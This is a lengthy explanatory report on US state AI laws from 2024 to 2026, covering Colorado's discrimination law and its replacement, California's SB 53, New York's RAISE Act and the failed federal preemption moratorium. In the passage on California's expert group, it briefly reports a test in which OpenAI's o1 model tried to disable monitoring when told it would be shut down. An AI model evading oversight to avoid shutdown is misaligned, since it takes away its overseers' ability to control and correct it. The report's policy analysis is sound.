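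Supporters also answered the complaint about paperwork. *Victory in Virginia*, a post by a group that had campaigned for HB 2094, praised a clause that let companies reuse an assessment written for an equivalent law in another state. Colorado's law had a similar clause and also let one assessment cover several comparable systems. If states had kept their laws alike, a company would not have needed a separate assessment for each state.

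Some civil-liberties and consumer groups also objected to the bills. The privacy organisation EPIC opposed Virginia's unless the legislature amended it. According to a news report republished by the R Street Institute, consumer groups objected that the bills waived their requirements where there was "sufficient human review", which they expected to mean an employee approving whatever the software produced. Advocates had already criticised New York City's 2021 law on hiring software for that reason. Legislators responded by writing broader definitions, which gave Ball more to object to. Workday, which sells hiring software and was defending a discrimination lawsuit over it, endorsed the working group's efforts.

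### Virginia, Texas and Connecticut

Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed HB 2094 on 24 March 2025. In *Governor's Veto* (Office of the Governor of Virginia), he called it a "burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework" and pointed to his own executive order, which already governed the state's use of AI. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2025), he also argued that the framework was too rigid for a fast-changing technology, that it would weigh most on small companies without legal departments, and that existing laws already protected consumers. Youngkin put the cost to developers at nearly $30 million, a figure that left out deployers, who had more of the duties. The House sustained the veto on 2 April.

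Ball had made most of these points, but so had others. On the day the Senate passed the bill, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked Youngkin to veto it, arguing that the state should rely on existing laws first and that nobody had studied the effect on small businesses. Davis Polk noted the similarity to President Trump's January executive order on AI. Caroli attributed the veto to the national mood against regulation and to Virginia's "Republican majority", though Democrats narrowly controlled both houses. She named the Chamber and R Street among the bill's leading opponents and did not mention Ball. Youngkin's stated reasons did not include Ball's most distinctive argument, that the bill copied Europe.

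In Texas, Capriglione introduced a much narrower bill on 14 March 2025. The legislature passed a version of it, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June. The law forbids developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and under it disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. This is closer to what Ball had asked for than any other outcome, and his post on the draft was early and detailed. But R Street had also campaigned against the bill, and the change was also what Republicans in Austin and Washington wanted, having objected to disparate impact long before anyone applied it to AI. Without a statement from Capriglione about why he narrowed the bill, its similarity to Ball's proposals is only weak evidence of Ball's influence.

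Connecticut's first bill, which Ball called the least offensive of the family, died in 2024 after the governor threatened a veto, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Ball had not yet written about any of these bills at length. Maroney tried again in 2025, and the Senate passed his bill, but the House did not vote on it. According to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, a narrower state law that began to apply in October 2026 requires employers that give formal notice of mass layoffs to disclose whether AI was involved.

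The Forum's withdrawal is the event most plausibly connected to the newsletters. Within two weeks of Ball's post accusing the Forum of importing European regulation, Polonetsky denied the accusation. The report republished by R Street named R Street and the Mercatus Center, where Ball worked, as organisations that had targeted the Forum. It also described Thierer challenging Polonetsky on social media on 24 January, before Ball's post. Ball was therefore probably one of several people who made the role uncomfortable for the Forum. In April, Senator Ted Cruz sent a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) demanding the Forum's records on the working group. He repeated the claim that the Forum had assisted with the Texas bill, which the Forum had denied six weeks earlier.

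### Colorado replaces its law

A state task force spent months trying to simplify Colorado's law. In January 2025 it reported "firm disagreement" over the definition of a substantial factor, which Ball cited as proof that Colorado did not know how to implement its own statute. Lawmakers then considered but did not pass a bill that would have removed the duty of reasonable care and exempted many open-weight developers. In an August 2025 special session, they postponed the law from February to June 2026.

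On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's law. It argued, among other things, that the law compelled speech and was unconstitutionally vague because it did not define key terms, including "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination". The statute defines the first two at length but not the third. xAI also objected that the law permitted discrimination meant to increase diversity, and the statute does contain that exception. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later.

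Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* reports that on 27 April a magistrate judge approved an arrangement that xAI and Colorado's Attorney General had both requested. The state would not enforce the law until 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI would file once the state had adopted its rules. Reports often described this as a court blocking the law, but no judge had decided whether the law was constitutional.

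Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. It passed the House 57–6 and the Senate 34–1, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. The comparison below draws on National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) and Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026).

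| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a system under the law | Its output assists a decision and could alter it | Its output "materially influences" a decision |
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Yes, with an exemption for some small businesses | No |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes, but a prominent public posting is enough |
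| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction of data, appeal with human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review if commercially reasonable |
| Private lawsuits | No | No |
| Start date | 1 February 2026, then 30 June 2026; never took effect | 1 January 2027 |

Under the new law, Ball's hypothetical employer would still have duties if the chatbot ranked applicants and the ranking materially influenced who got an interview, but not if it only summarised their résumés for a human reader. The law has no small-business exemption, but this makes little difference to small firms because the old exemption mostly covered documents that nobody has to write any more.

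The replacement dropped the parts Ball had criticised most, the risk programmes and impact assessments, and kept the notices and appeals. But Polis had complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the original in May 2024, before Ball's posts on the subject. The replacement followed the recommendations of a working group Polis had convened. The lawsuit and the June deadline explain why legislators agreed within two weeks after failing to for two years.

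The replacement's details were still unsettled in late October 2026. The Attorney General published interim rules on 6 October and held a hearing on them on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The Attorney General had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw pointed out that this offer would not bind the office later. Businesses therefore had to prepare for 1 January 2027 without final rules, although the agreement with xAI could delay enforcement well beyond that date.

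## The second round of frontier bills: SB 53 and the RAISE Act

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked Li, Cuéllar and Chayes to study frontier models. Their group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), on 17 June 2025. Arvind Narayanan, who had called the 10^26-operation threshold rather arbitrary, was one of the outside reviewers of the March draft. The report took no position on any particular bill, but SB 53, California's next frontier AI law, quotes the report's principles in its opening findings.

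### What the expert group recommended

The group, whose motto was "trust but verify", wanted companies to publish more about how they test and secure their models, and outsiders to be able to check that information. It cited an index in which the main developers' average scores for openness were 34 percent on training data, 31 percent on how they reduce risks and 15 percent on the effects of their models in use. It also wanted legal protection for independent evaluators and for whistleblowers, including employees who report conduct that breaks a company's safety policy but no law. Under its proposals, developers would have to report serious incidents and users could do so voluntarily.

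Newsom had asked for evidence, which the group defined broadly to include simulations, forecasts and adversarial tests as well as harm that had already happened. Its main historical example was the oil industry, where ExxonMobil's own researchers forecast global warming fairly accurately while the company stressed uncertainty in public. For AI, it cited laboratory results, including a test of OpenAI's o1 model. When testers gave the model information indicating that they were monitoring it and would shut it down, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5 percent of cases. The group did not think such results showed an immediate danger. Under its definition, though, a legislature could act before a disaster, which SB 1047's critics had been most reluctant to accept.

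It was also less critical of thresholds than Newsom had been. It called them "often imperfect but necessary" and advised legislators to include a way to change both the measure and the number. It warned against thresholds based on company size, because a small developer can produce an influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had.

According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the group's recommendations "mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed", apart from legal liability. The recommendations do match SB 1047 on published safety plans, outside checks and whistleblower protection. But the group's eight principles did not include a shutdown capability or a ban on releasing risky models, both of which were in SB 1047.

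### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's new bill was SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the same developer. It drops the $100 million cost condition from SB 1047 and places most of the duties on a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

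A startup with revenue of $40 million that trains such a model must publish a short report when it releases the model, giving the startup's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* was therefore wrong that only companies earning $500 million or more must comply. However, the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the startup would not face them.

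A large developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework has to explain how the company decides whether a model has a dangerous capability, what it does if so, how it protects the weights from theft, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The state does not set standards for these answers, so a company can comply by following a weak framework, but it breaks the law if it skips a test the framework promises. If the company changes the framework, it must publish a justification within 30 days.

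With each new model, the company publishes summaries of its risk assessments and says how much third parties were involved. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

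This is much narrower than SB 1047's definition of critical harm. In the earlier example, where criminals use a model to do $600 million of damage to an electricity network, the developer could have faced a $20 million penalty under SB 1047. The damage is too small to count under SB 53, and probably wouldn't count at any size because people were directing the attack. The developer would owe the state a penalty only if it had broken its own framework or another of the act's reporting rules, and the maximum would be $1 million per violation. The victims could still sue for negligence, since SB 53 leaves other law in place. Transformer pointed out that published safety policies might help them show what precautions the industry considers normal, as Mowshowitz had argued about SB 1047.

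Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a company may not have to report the theft of even its most dangerous model until someone is hurt.

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the act, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or their managers. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have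 dismissed the employee anyway.

These rules are close to what Anthropic proposed to Wicks in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline it had asked for and not received. But SB 53 leaves out Anthropic's proposal that a developer share the liability when a weakness in its plan contributes to a catastrophe.

### The RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on 12 June 2025, five days before the Californian group reported. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill, which was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and models trained to imitate a covered one (distillation) at a computing cost above $5 million. Developers had to write and publish a safety plan and could not release a model that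 would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act required a report when an event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The firm lists penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

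Accounts of the RAISE Act disagree on two points. In a September 2025 analysis, California staff wrote that it protects whistleblowers among employees and contractors, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, described a third-party review of safety plans. The California analysis links to the "A" print of the Assembly bill, but the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) identifies the act as the later "B" print. The staff were therefore probably describing an earlier draft, the same kind of mistake that newsletter readers of SB 1047 made in 2024.

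| | SB 1047, final text (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE as passed (June 2025) | RAISE as finally enacted (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million; some distilled models | Closely follows SB 53 |
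| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | Company sets the content and must follow it | Required | Closely follows SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | No | In earlier drafts | No |
| Reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 72 hours |
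| Highest penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, mostly only after harm or imminent risk | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, but not contractors | In earlier drafts | No provisions in the act |
| State body | Board of Frontier Models and an existing agency | No new regulator | None | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
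| Outcome | Vetoed | In force since 1 January 2026 | Replaced before taking effect | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

Most of the SB 1047 clauses that the newsletters had argued over are missing from both enacted laws. Neither law includes SB 1047's general duty of reasonable care, its shutdown rule or its ban on release. SB 53 also dropped the rule that operators of computing clusters identify their customers, and it does not mention derivative models as such. Its exclusion for public information resembles SB 1047's June wording but adds that the public version must be in "a substantially similar form". The exclusion would therefore not cover a model that combined scattered virology papers into instructions for a weapon, the example Calvin had worried about.

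### Opponents of SB 1047 who accepted SB 53

Ball served as a White House adviser on AI in 2025 and then joined the Foundation for American Innovation. He told Transformer he was about 75 percent confident that SB 53 would become law by the end of September. He did not think mandatory disclosures about biological risk would make ordinary Americans trust AI companies more, but said "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". Ball called the bill a "victory for reasonable voices" in TechCrunch's interview article *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*.

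This was consistent with what he had written in 2024. He had objected to holding developers responsible for other people's fine-tuning, to a state board with vague influence and to uncertain standards of care, and SB 53 had none of these. He had also suggested splitting SB 1047 into separate measures on audits, whistleblowers and transparency, and SB 53 kept the last two.

Meta had opposed SB 1047, as Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* recorded. Its spokesperson did not endorse SB 53, but told TechCrunch that the company supported regulation that balanced guardrails with innovation and that the bill was "a step in that direction", though it could be better.

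Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. Its reasons, reprinted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), were that the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and that without the bill companies might cut back their safety programmes to compete. The first reason is unfair to SB 1047's final text, which left most precautions to the developer's judgement. The second is more persuasive. Anthropic already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so the law cost it little and stopped rivals from saving money by doing less.

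In Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), Ball wrote that "transparency" was no longer a useful description of a bill, since legislators used it for almost anything. One of his examples, a New York bill, would have required every developer of generative AI, however small, to list the web address of every source in its training data. His examples did not include SB 53 or RAISE, and his complaint fits them badly because their thresholds exempt small developers. He concluded that only broad federal preemption could deal with so many bills.

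### Who still objected, and to what

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, called this "very disingenuous" because OpenAI had never set out what federal regulation it wanted. SB 53 contains a much narrower version of the idea, which gives no credit for signing the EU code but lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of California's if it is at least substantially equivalent.

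The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. In their joint letter, which the committee's analysis reprints, they objected mainly to the $500 million revenue threshold. They argued that small companies could also build dangerous models and quoted the expert group's warning against such thresholds.

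They had quoted it accurately. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose a catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed". But this objection could be met only by putting more duties on small companies or by dropping the duties on everyone, and the opponents of SB 1047 had spent most of 2024 warning that the bill would crush small companies.

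Their complaint about fine-tuning had more substance. Other companies routinely adapt published models, sometimes making them more dangerous, and the trade groups wanted a statement that the original developer had no duties for versions substantially modified by unaffiliated parties. SB 53 has no such statement. It requires a developer to report incidents involving "its" frontier models but does not specify whether a copy altered by an unaffiliated party still counts. The consequence is far smaller than it would have been under SB 1047, because the developer would owe a report rather than damages.

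They were less careful about penalties and deadlines. They objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error", although $1 million is the maximum and the amount must depend on how serious the violation is. They also criticised the quarterly summaries without mentioning that a company may propose a different schedule. They argued that existing law protected whistleblowers well enough, but that law mostly covers people who report illegal conduct, so an employee who saw a company ignore its own safety policy might have had no protection.

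Some critics raised general objections rather than disputing specific clauses. A columnist in Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* pointed out that legal battles had held back housing in California and asked how far legislators could go before technology companies left. Transformer noticed that the industry had become quieter, taking its complaints about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws to Wiener's office in private instead of to newspapers.

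The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) used the expert report against the law, quoting its statement that "transparency alone is insufficient". The quotation is fair, because the report recommended transparency together with independent verification, and the bill no longer required verification by the time it reached Newsom.

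### How SB 53 became weaker

The Assembly committee's July amendments would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date the committee's staff chose to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The text of 5 September had no audit requirement. By then the legislature had also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and stopped the Attorney General from changing the definition of a covered developer. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, although Transformer's article still described them as protected. The risk assessments for models used internally became confidential.

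Staff wrote that these changes were meant "to address opposition concerns", and the trade groups thanked Wiener for several of them. Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. Wiener said that in 2024 the same office had offered no input while the text could still change. The September text therefore seems to have come from company objections and work with the governor's office. CalMatters still called it unclear whether the governor would support the amended bill. No source credits a newsletter with any of the changes.

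The Senate accepted the Assembly's version of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The governor's office described the law as "commonsense guardrails" in its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). In his signing statement, Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

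### Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act

New York soon used the blueprint. Mowshowitz had published a guide to the RAISE Act, *RTFB*, shortly after the bill passed. He strongly supported it, found it short and simple, and cited polling in which 84 percent of New Yorkers supported it, though he admitted that few of them cared much about the subject. He reported that Andreessen Horowitz had circulated a memo against the bill before the vote, and he expected more lobbying. He also shared a forecast from OpenAI's o3-pro model, which gave the bill a 65 percent chance of being enacted as it stood and a 15 percent chance of being enacted with negotiated changes.

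A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the guide pointed out that a model costing $99 million would escape coverage however much compute it used, and that cheaper hardware would make this easier. Mowshowitz had lamented the same weakness in SB 1047 in June 2024.

The lobbying he had expected came. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that one industry group had spent at least $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. The AI Alliance, which campaigned on behalf of open-source developers, claimed that RAISE would be "far more onerous than any established framework globally". That claim is hard to reconcile with the EU's AI Act, which presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of RAISE's threshold, carry systemic risk, and which also regulates thousands of ordinary uses.

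Supporters feared that Governor Kathy Hochul would weaken the RAISE Act. A forum post, *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, asked New Yorkers to press her not to cut the bill down to "parity with SB 53". On 19 December 2025 she did most of what supporters had feared, signing the act on condition that the legislature replace much of it. New York governors often do this through chapter amendments, changes that the legislature agrees to pass in its next session. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her explanation that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

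The amended RAISE Act took SB 53's revenue test, its framework and much of its wording. It lowered the fines and has no audit requirement or whistleblower rules, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. It also dropped the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes a substantial overhaul, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact. Both descriptions are defensible, since developers still have to publish a plan and report incidents, but Cooley's better conveys how much the sponsors lost.

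The drafters copied the amendments' wording from California's law, but that does not explain why Hochul wanted the changes. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributed them to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules, and the sponsors complained of millions of dollars in lobbying. There was also a respectable argument for a common standard, as the expert group had urged states to work towards harmonised rules so that developers would not face conflicting ones. The most likely explanation is industry pressure together with a ready-made Californian text. Newsletter criticism probably had little influence, since the best-known newsletter guide to the bill had asked Hochul's voters to support it unamended.

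One small change to the RAISE Act addresses part of the complaint about fine-tuning that the trade groups made without success in California in 2024. According to Hochul's approval memo, as cited in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated party has modified may describe the limits of its knowledge.

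Hochul's version of the RAISE Act differed from SB 53. New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also created an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, that can make binding rules and charges large developers for the cost of oversight. In February 2024 Ball had criticised the Frontier Model Division's discretion and fees. The New York office also charges fees, and it has broader rulemaking power than the Division would have had.

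### The return of the audit

California's act has a year's head start on New York's, but that year offers outsiders little evidence of how well it works. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties. The first anonymised summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due from 1 January 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect. The Department of Technology must recommend by then whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, but any change would require the legislature to pass another law.

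In June 2025 the expert group noted bills in Illinois and New York that included annual third-party audits. New York dropped the audits, but Illinois returned to the idea in SB 315, which provides for them annually. In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 offered a voluntary alternative. Under his 2025 proposal, state-approved private bodies would certify developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits.

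In 2024, SB 1047 would have required auditors to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care, when nobody had agreed what careful AI development involved. The audits that the Assembly committee added to SB 53 would only have checked whether a company was following its own protocol. An auditor could do that without an agreed standard, by comparing the tests the company promised with records of the tests it ran, but a company with a poor plan could pass. SB 53 as enacted does not require these audits, so checking whether a company follows its protocol depends on employees who are willing to report what they see and on whatever outside assessment the company chooses to arrange and describe.

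## The push for federal preemption, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, while legislators in California and New York were still working on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the US House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing such laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July. Its supporters tried again that autumn through a defence bill, and in December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

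### What Congress can override

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes preemption as Congress overriding state laws with national standards. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail over state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also name the state laws it wants to displace. Congress has power over interstate commerce, and developers sell AI models across state lines, so it could almost certainly replace SB 53 with a federal statute.

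However, Congress may regulate people and companies but may not tell states what laws to pass. For that reason, the Supreme Court in 2018 struck down a federal law that forbade states to legalise sports betting. An article on Lawfare called the House moratorium "likely at odds with the 10th Amendment", which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government, but that claim is doubtful. In the betting case, the court explained that a 1978 law forbidding states to enforce rules on airline fares is valid because it in effect gives airlines a right to set their own prices. The House moratorium used similar wording, and a court could have read it as giving AI companies a right to operate free of state rules.

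Unlike a national standard, a moratorium suspends state rules without replacing them with federal ones. The newsletter Obsolete, in *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, called the idea unprecedented and contrasted it with the uniform trucking rules that Congress created in 1994. The example does not fit well because the 1994 law mainly stopped states from regulating truckers' prices, routes and services, and left those to the market, much as a 1978 law had done for airlines. It is therefore a precedent for removing state economic regulation without replacing it. But it let states keep their safety rules, which makes it a poor precedent for doing the same to rules meant to prevent harm.

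### Where the learning period came from

Adam Thierer proposed the moratorium in a post for the R Street Institute shortly after Polis signed Colorado's discrimination law in May 2024. He called it a "learning period" in which legislators would find out which problems deserved regulation before writing new rules. He presented the idea to Congress's Joint Economic Committee on 4 June 2024, while SB 1047 was in the California Assembly (Thierer, 2024).

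Thierer's main precedents were the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce, and a 2004 law that limited early federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight. Both were much narrower than a moratorium on AI laws, since the tax act dealt with one kind of state measure and the spaceflight act restrained a federal agency. Thierer acknowledged part of the difficulty, writing that preemption would be challenging because AI touches almost every field.

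The 2024 proposal was also more even-handed than the version the House passed. Thierer wanted to limit new federal mandates as well as state ones, and he accepted exceptions for areas of traditional state authority, such as education, insurance and law enforcement. He submitted the idea to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 3 April 2025, in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025). On 13 May the committee approved a ten-year moratorium that bound only the states and had no exceptions for education or insurance.

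### The ten-year moratorium, clause by clause

The moratorium was one subsection of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1*, a budget bill of more than a thousand pages. It follows an appropriation of $500 million for the Department of Commerce to modernise its computer systems with commercial AI. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce, though states could still have passed such laws.

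The moratorium's definitions were very broad. An AI system was any tool that operated "in whole or in part" using AI. An automated decision system was "any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics" or AI that produced a score, classification or recommendation to materially influence a human decision. A bank's credit scorecard from the 1990s would have counted as one. Ball had complained for months that states defined AI so broadly that their bills covered ordinary software. In the moratorium, the same breadth would have made more state laws unenforceable.

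One exception was for laws that helped AI. To qualify, a law had to meet three conditions together:

- its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to simplify procedures such as licensing and procurement;
- it placed no substantive requirement on AI, unless federal law imposed the requirement or a generally applicable law treated comparable non-AI systems in the same way;
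- any fee or bond was reasonable and the same for AI as for comparable systems.

The drafters seem to have intended the second condition to protect general laws, such as those on discrimination or fraud. But they joined the conditions with "and", so read literally, the exception covered only laws that met every condition. A state civil rights act meets the second condition because it treats a biased algorithm like a biased manager, but it falls outside the exception because its primary purpose is not to help companies deploy AI.

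Such an act could still have survived if it did not count as a law "regulating" AI. A court would probably have read the text that way, since the act regulates employers and does not mention software. But a company being sued could have argued that the exception would hardly need to mention general laws if the moratorium never covered them.

The other exception covered any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty". This spared state laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but it also meant that states could easily avoid the moratorium by making violations of their AI rules a crime. In 2026 a Tennessee senator proposed making it a serious felony to train a model that could develop an emotional relationship with a user, a bill Ball called "morally disgusting". The House text would have let Tennessee enforce that bill while suspending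 milder laws with civil fines.

The Senate Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz, rewrote the moratorium in June. The budget bill was moving through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but lets senators remove provisions that have no real effect on the budget. Cantwell (2025), in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, explains that under the committee's version a state would have to accept the moratorium to receive funds from BEAD, the federal broadband expansion programme. Congress had put about $42 billion into BEAD in 2021.

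The link to broadband money changed the moratorium, at least formally, from a ban into a funding condition that states could refuse. A rich state could have refused the funds and kept its AI laws, but a poor rural state would have found that much harder. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposed the moratorium, Cruz's team used vague language that reached further than the team publicly claimed.

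### Child safety, deepfakes and discrimination

Both sides described the text as clearer than it was. Thierer, in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, wrote that states could still pass new technology-neutral rules. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, which he wrote with Kevin Frazier, described the provision as covering any law that "specifically targets" AI, but the word "specifically" was not in the text the House passed. The Lawfare article claimed that no state could have regulated AI "in any way", which ignores general laws and is wrong about criminal ones. But it quoted a shorter wording than the one the House passed, so it may have been written without knowledge of the criminal exception.

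Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) also found that the wording could preempt a wide range of laws. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published the most useful guide, because she went through state laws one at a time and marked the doubtful cases. The table applies the House text to the main kinds of law in dispute.

| State law | Unenforceable under the House text? | Reason |
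|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 discrimination law | Yes | Regulates AI systems directly, with civil penalties |
| Older civil rights and consumer protection laws | Probably not | They regulate employers and sellers, though the exception for general laws was badly drafted |
| Crimes involving AI-generated sexual images | No | Criminal penalties |
| Victims' right to sue over sexual deepfakes | Uncertain | May depend on whether the law covers all faked images or only those made with AI |
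| Civil penalties for election deepfakes | Probably | These laws often single out AI-generated content |
| Age checks and warnings for chatbots | Yes, unless a violation is a crime | Restrict AI systems directly |
| Limits on social media feeds for children | Arguable | Software that recommends posts may be an automated decision system |
| Limits on rent-setting software | Yes, unless a violation is a crime | Regulate automated decision systems |
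| Frontier AI laws such as SB 53 | Yes | Regulate AI models, with civil penalties |

Thierer was right that people could still have sued for discrimination under the older laws, but his critics were right that they would have lost the notices, explanations and assessments that tell someone there is anything to sue about. Criminal laws against deepfakes would have remained, although the critics sometimes implied that every protection would disappear. Victims of deepfakes stood to lose the right to bring a case themselves without waiting for a prosecutor. The critics' case was strongest on child safety, because the newest laws covered chatbots and recommendation systems, and few of them were criminal.

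Cantwell also pointed out that the text did not exempt a state's own purchasing, an issue the newsletters rarely discussed. Maryland requires its agencies to check that AI systems have adequate safeguards before buying them, and in her reading the state could no longer have enforced that rule.

### The 99 to 1 vote

At about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment removing the moratorium from the bill. According to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), the amendment came from Cantwell and two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Susan Collins.

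Blackburn had made a deal with Cruz two days earlier to shorten the moratorium to five years and protect laws on children's online safety. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB* that the deal would have let technology companies sue if a state obligation "overly burdens" them, which he thought would defeat the protection. Blackburn then withdrew from the deal. In a statement quoted in *Senate Strikes Potential AI Moratorium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, she said that until Congress passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens".

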